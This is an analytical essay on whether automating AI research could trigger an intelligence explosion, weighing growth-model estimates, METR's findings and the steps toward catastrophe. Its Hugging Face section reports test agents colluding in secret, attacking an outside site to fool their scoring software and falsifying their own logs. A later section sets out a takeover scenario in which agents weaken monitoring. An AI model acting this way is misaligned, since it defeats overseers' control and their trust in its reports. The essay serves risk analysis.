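The assumption that R grows in step with A is a strong one. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which automating invention leads to runaway growth only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part of the work, growth stays steady. A less strict version assumes that AI can partly make up for what it can't do. If doubling the AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^a, growth accelerates when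 a × λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, a would have to exceed 0.75. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research, but that figure doesn't measure a, because it counts supervised tasks and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/β instead of estimating λ and β separately. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used an estimate that AI methods become three times as efficient each year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments had each grown about threefold a year too, so the ratio was 1. At that ratio, research effort has to double each time methods become twice as efficient to keep the pace constant.

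They then asked how much of that effort comes from better AI. Across published models, doubling effective computing power adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each point must raise research effort by about 15% for those 4.5 points to double it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points.

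On these figures, the loop supplies just over half the growth in effort it would need to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers much more per step than early ones did. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR.

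It is imprecise enough to change the answer. The paper also lists a higher estimate of efficiency gains, tenfold a year. The fourfold productivity figure is doubtful too, and Redwood Research guessed 1.55 for the same model. Putting these numbers into the paper's formula gives the following loop strengths, where anything above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
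|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic's staff survey) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 1.55× (Redwood Research) | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The 1.18 is the least plausible figure in the table. It combines a survey result that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high with an efficiency estimate that fits poorly with the rest of their data. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, the ECI should have risen by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI measured a rise of 14. A threefold efficiency gain would imply a rise of about 17. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop was too weak to keep speeding itself up in the period Cunningham and colleagues studied, though nobody knows by how much.

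Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, a range that includes the table's 0.18. He reasons that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, and that these would remain even if AI did all the research.

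Naam also doubts that full automation is close. Without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each with that chance of success and no retries, an agent would finish it 22% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the problem because agents can often notice a failure and try again, but an unnoticed error would spoil all the work built on it.

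Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, also fitted an economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because AI's contribution to research effort could grow faster than the effort needed to keep growth steady. In both worked cases above, that required effort rises with each doubling of A, by 68% with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6 and by 152% with the values swapped. If AI doubles the available effort each time, it covers the first increase but not the second.

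Computer chips have become harder to improve, but only gradually. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that keeping up the usual rate of doubling in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly twenty times over that period, so each doubling required only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the labour available to design chips, progress would have accelerated enormously, but it didn't because people still had to do the designing.

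### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The case for continued acceleration does not depend on the loop having been strong enough in the past. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that finding. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged METR's view that the pace could accelerate further by default. Cunningham and Whitfill had reached a similar position in July, when they listed several possible bottlenecks but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

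The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel goes further and expects a sudden change like the one in mathematics. OpenAI reported that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the hardest in the field, three years after AI models were still struggling with addition. Patel thinks AI is good at mathematics because it is very persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring areas. It also improves fast wherever software can check its answers and it can practise thousands of times. He believes AI research has the same properties. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop.

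#### How researchers check results

A computer can check a formal proof completely, and a correct proof stays correct. Some AI research comes close to this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can run a proposed change and time it. People have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder, whereas the best AI model METR tested added only about 1.5%. Few easy gains were left for the models, but Patel's comparison should work best for this kind of research.

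*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents so far have mostly made the easiest improvements. This can produce a burst of progress when a company first uses agents, followed by a slowdown until a better model can make harder ones.

Other results are much harder to check than proofs. A new network design may help a small model but not a large one, or the reverse. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimated that training methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If so, experiments on small models miss much of the progress in large ones. Test scores can also improve without a matching gain in general ability.

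In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson asks whether skill in one field carries over to others. An AI that becomes superhuman at mathematics might find everything else easier to learn, or developers might have to train it separately in each field. He leans towards separate training, and points out that AI has not yet made much difference to most jobs outside mathematics and coding. But Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only the abilities that help AI research, not broad skill. They think an acceleration confined to tasks that are easy to check is more likely in the near future than a general one.

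#### What experiments cost

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Automated researchers that thought ten times as fast would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour therefore contributes a third of research effort, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, Patel's fifty-fold increase in labour would raise effort only 3.7-fold. With λ = 0.8, growth would initially be 2.8 times as fast. This assumes that extra thinking can make up for some of the missing experiments. The gain would be larger if clever analysis can replace most experiments, and smaller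 if researchers can't work without more of them. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

The time and hardware that experiments need also limit how much models can practise. A thousand half-hour experiments take about three weeks on one machine, and much less on many. A thousand month-long training runs would take 83 years if run one after another, or an impossible amount of hardware if run at once. Models can therefore practise small experiments as they practised mathematics, but they will get far fewer attempts at the decisions that matter most.

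More money could loosen this limit, because better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second feedback loop in a fuller version of their model, but expect it to work more slowly. Chips also need data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

#### What research taste adds

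Research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run, matters more when each experiment uses a lot of computing power. A company with poor taste could waste any amount of it. If better taste raises the share of experiments that succeed from one in ten to one in five, the company gets twice as many successes from the same chips. Better taste could therefore ease the shortage of computing power.

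Some evidence suggests that models' research taste is improving. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and making a good decision within a project may be much easier than choosing a project worth doing. Claude Opus 4.8 committed early to poor ideas in the shadow evaluation, which is evidence that this difference matters.

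Patel's analogy is therefore strongest for making existing methods run faster, where software can score each attempt within minutes, and weakest for new designs whose benefits show up only in a large training run. AI research could progress as mathematics has if most of the remaining gains come from many small improvements, but faster thinking will help much less if they depend on a few expensive experiments that may fail.

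### Which measurements would change the estimates

The most direct way to measure λ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive with people, but companies could do it with AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

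Drawing on experiments with groups of agents, Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in less time but helps much less with harder problems. The gains from extra agents diminish quickly and may stop altogether. If hard research problems behave this way, λ is far lower than forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume, and running millions of copies would achieve little. But a company has thousands of separate questions to investigate, and many agents would be more useful spread across those questions than all working on one problem.

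To estimate β, researchers need to know how fast methods are improving relative to the effort behind them. Companies would have to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, along with their research spending adjusted for falling chip prices. Researchers could then tell whether methods are improving threefold or tenfold a year, the difference between a weak loop and a self-sustaining one in the table.

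The automated share depends on the proportion of a company's research budget that goes to running AI models, which no company has published. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Given those estimates, in the model with λ/β at 1, running AI would have to make up at least half of research spending for the loop to sustain itself. At 15%, the loop would fall slightly short of sustaining itself even if the entire budget went to running AI.

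OpenAI's records show this spending rising very quickly. It was still near zero per researcher in February, according to a chart described by Simon Willison (2026). For October, OpenAI reported $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That could rival a researcher's salary, but the experiments, which this comparison leaves out, may cost much more than either.

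### What the November data changed

METR's report casts doubt on the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β to 1 on the assumption that progress was steady, but progress at Anthropic no longer seems to be. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so faster improvement in methods has to explain the acceleration. If larger training runs normally account for between a third and a half of progress, methods must now be improving 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as before. The loop may have become much stronger, but estimating its strength would also require knowing how fast research effort grew over the same months, which Anthropic has not published.

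In the staff polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If total research effort doubled, the loop would pass the paper's threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. The leading models gain that much in about four months, so the result would be close. If only labour doubled, and labour is a third of research effort, the gap between the models would have to be under 1.5 points, or nearly six weeks of progress. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and even taken literally they don't clearly show a self-sustaining loop.

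Naam's evidence changed less. In July he estimated that OpenAI's agents could complete tasks about 15 minutes long 80% of the time, and his calculation from the company's newer figures gives 16 minutes. But the agents' success rate on longer tasks rose substantially, which matters if researchers can correct the failures with little effort.

After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Hanson doubts that the gains are what they seem and mentions other possible explanations, including a one-time jump, developers training models to do well on the measured tasks, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning.

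More data from Anthropic could show whether the acceleration was a one-time jump or is continuing, but perhaps not quickly. If the company's scores keep rising at 1.9 times the old rate, the jump was probably a one-time event. A self-sustaining loop should raise the rate further, even if computing power grows no faster. In the worked case with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, however, growth speeds up by only 15% with each doubling of A. At that pace, it would take four or five doublings of A for growth to rise from the bottom to the top of METR's confidence interval for the acceleration, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

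## The steps from faster AI research to catastrophe

Faster AI research could lead to catastrophe only through several further steps. AI would have to take over enough of the research to speed it up greatly. The resulting systems would have to gain capabilities faster than people can build safeguards. Then the systems would have to act against their makers' wishes, or people would have to misuse them, and efforts to contain the damage would have to fail. A person can accept METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled and still doubt any of the later steps.

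### A warning signed by people at the laboratories

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should take the whole sequence seriously. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and Jeff Clune, who helped build The AI Scientist. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed, in a personal capacity according to the Greek site Infocom. Some people with access to private data therefore share the worry, but the paper's argument relies on published evidence.

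The argument begins with the number of automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI's computers can produce roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens for research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If a future model did expert work at that rate, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that running an expert-level model would take no more computing power than running today's models, and it leaves out the computing power needed for the researchers' experiments.

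Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and there were no other bottlenecks. They use estimates of λ/β from three subfields of AI, but in two of them the 90% range includes values below 1, at which growth would slow down instead of accelerating.

The paper describes three kinds of risk. AI capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. People could lose oversight of AI development, and then control of the systems it produces. Whoever had the best AI could escape the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another.

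Chan and colleagues present an intelligence explosion as a possibility. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and accept that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to start one. They are also unsure what an explosion would do. AI could surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it did so in general, which would give society more time to respond. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for laboratory experiments and supplies of special materials. They recommend acting now, before anyone knows whether an explosion is coming, because the stakes are high and preparations take years. They want governments to require reports on automated research, develop ways to slow it down and write emergency plans.

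### From automated research to weaker safeguards

Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because it would give them an edge over competitors. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028, AI will be able to build its own successor without people.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a calmer view, in which AI tools in a research team resemble the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Anthropic's figures give this view some support. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But METR found that progress had only about doubled, so most of the extra code evidently does little to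 produce better models. The comparison with spreadsheets works while people direct the research, as they do at Anthropic, but would fail if agents began to direct it.

Safeguards could fall behind because AI can't speed up everything equally. Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that faster research may make capabilities advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient, while a virus spreads by itself.

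Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place no matter how good AI becomes, because it requires a new law or a factory. At the old pace of AI research, the models in use by then would be 18 months more advanced than those the safeguard's designers knew. If research moved twice as fast, the models would be ahead by what used to be three years of progress, and if it moved ten times as fast, by fifteen years.

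AI could also speed up the safeguards. Chan and colleagues think protection could keep up with the threat in computer security, because attackers and defenders both work with software. Chen and colleagues used agents to train bad behaviour out of small models, which shows that AI can already do some safety research, at least when software can score the results. But companies have a commercial reason to put capabilities first. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" with fewer constraints, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

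### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. Flaws in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.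 They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records examined contained false entries, although the ones the investigators found were all small.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information, but the investigators say they marked every place where it removed something important to their conclusions.

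The 2024 incident had an innocent explanation, because apparently nobody had told The AI Scientist to leave its time limit alone. A missing instruction does not explain this attack, because Wijk and colleagues quote agents that recognised it as outside their assignment and joined it anyway. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The agents were confused about how the test worked, which is different from being confused about what they were allowed to do.

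A reader of Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency": the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating or hiding information helped. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so it offers little reassurance. It also doesn't explain some of the behaviour. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports that agents often risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and helped others when doing so didn't help with their own task.

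The incident is still limited evidence about AI agents in general. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026) for Redwood Research, an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. The agents' deception seemed aimed at the scoring software and rarely at people. The setting was also a hacking test, so agents doing ordinary research might behave better. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, models broke rules much more often when the permitted route was blocked, as it was for the agents with impossible tasks.

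### Harm that needs no misbehaving AI

People could also cause a catastrophe with AI that does what they ask. Chan and colleagues describe a country that uses an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might attack first. Within a country, automating important parts of government could let a leader seize power without the cooperation of the people who now do that work.

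Competition makes a monopoly on power harder to achieve. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are on average only about four months behind closed ones, Hürriyet Daily News reports. But this short lag also gives more people who might misuse dangerous abilities access to them. And a four-month lead matters more when progress is fast. If AI advanced at ten times its old rate, four months would bring as much progress as more than three years did before.

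Some evidence suggests that companies struggle to control their users. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers. Those customers got around rules that Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in enforcing, though they were not building weapons.

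### Whether anyone could contain the damage

Cotra describes one way containment could fail. Agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers, weaken the monitoring that might reveal it, and bring in newer models as the company builds them. The company hands over more and more of its work to them, until the agents control how it develops AI. If governments and armies depend on the same systems by then, the agents could seize power outright.

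In August 2026 she thought agents would probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. She was comparing how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, and how ambitious and deceptive they were. Her fraction is hard to interpret because the rest of the way depends partly on how far governments come to rely on AI, and a hacking incident provides no evidence about that.

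One commenter on her post listed possible means of takeover, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear threats, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that her six-month figure applied only to setting up the hidden operation. A third wondered why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines without an internet connection. Chan and colleagues recommend such isolation for some work. It is a good precaution for a hacking test but would be harder to apply to agents that do a company's research, because they need its code and computing power.

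The damage at Hugging Face was limited, but the investigation gives little reason to think that containment limited it. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. OpenAI shut down part of its training system eight days later. Greenblatt, citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, adds that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. On this evidence, people could still switch the agents off, but they took a long time to learn that they needed to.

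### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

A sequence of events is less likely than any single event in it. If someone gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, multiplying the figures gives a 6% chance of catastrophe. With 80% for each step, the result is 41%, so a person can find every step likely and still think catastrophe probably won't happen.

Multiplying the chances of the steps gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. Judging the steps separately can give a very different result. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is easy to improve and hard to control, and each of the four steps has an 80% chance. In the other, each step has a 20% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each step, taken alone, a 50% chance, and multiplying those four figures gives about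 6%. But the chance of all four steps happening is 21%, the average of 41% in the first world and almost zero in the second.

| Step | Chance judged alone | Chance once the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up research | 50% | 50% |
| Safeguards fall behind | 50% | 68% |
| Systems misbehave or people misuse them | 50% | 76% |
| Nobody can contain the damage | 50% | 79% |
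| All four | 6% | 21% |

The figures in the last column rise because each step that happens makes it more likely that this is the dangerous world. A step can also make later steps less likely. A frightening incident may persuade people to strengthen their safeguards, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. The next incident would then be easier to contain than expected, and multiplying separate estimates for each step would overstate the risk.

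A real forecast can have fewer steps. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Rodriguez, gives about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year, and thinks AI systems would then probably take over. If "probably" means at least 50%, the chance of a takeover by this route is at least 17% on his view. His estimate already allows for the links between safeguards, misbehaviour and containment, but critics have fewer separate steps to examine.

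Multiplying the probabilities along a single chain of events also leaves out other routes to disaster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, treats an AI takeover as one of several challenges. If a takeover, an engineered pandemic and a war each had a 6.25% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 17.6%. Ruling out a takeover would lower this only to 12.1%. If the three always occurred together, however, the chance of at least one would be 6.25%.

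Some of these disasters could happen without automated research. For example, someone might use AI to make a biological weapon even if AI kept developing at its old pace. If a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% without automated research and 18% with it, automated research accounts for only 6 percentage points of the risk. Arguments about whether automated research justifies fear should be about that difference.

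### Anthropic's case that the risk was very low

In a February 2026 risk report on its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from these models automating research in any field was very low, because they could not take the first step. According to the report, Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the main evidence for its limits was a survey of 16 employees.

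METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found this evidence inadequate. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to the surrounding software, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer, but a 49% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

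Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR had no evidence that the company pressured them strongly, but noted that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a particular safety level, and from its introduction that their answers would help decide whether to rule that level out.

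METR published two versions of its review. In the original, it objected to Anthropic's report that no participant believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so METR dropped both complaints from the updated version. METR's main judgement did not change, and it recommended that people read the original.

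METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

Its most important criticism was that research doesn't have to be fully automated to become dangerous. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. The doubling that METR reported in November was a milder case of this, because people still led most of the work. A model that can't replace a researcher may therefore still greatly speed up research.

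### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", which doesn't depend on full automation. It refers to AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by that point, the company plans to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers and to monitor everything in its own AI development. The threshold applies when Anthropic either expects or observes such an acceleration, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

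In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when METR's later estimate has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Cotra said she based her judgement that the company had already crossed the threshold on her colleagues' November report and Anthropic's policy.

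Ord's objection to that reading was the strongest Rodriguez had seen. Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this jump lowers the acceleration to about 1.4. Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on the evidence Anthropic had redacted.

Anthropic then changed its position. On 2 November, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it might be approaching the threshold. In a new version on 10 November, five days after METR's report, it treated the threshold as reached, citing the current speed of its research and what it expected from its next models. Playtech points out that this is not evidence of a system that can improve itself without people.

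The first of the filing's 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Mint. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The decision about the threshold matters more, because it commits the company to particular safeguards. When Rodriguez wrote about the filing, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. If the promised security and monitoring are not yet in place, the models' capabilities are already ahead of the safeguards by the company's own standard.
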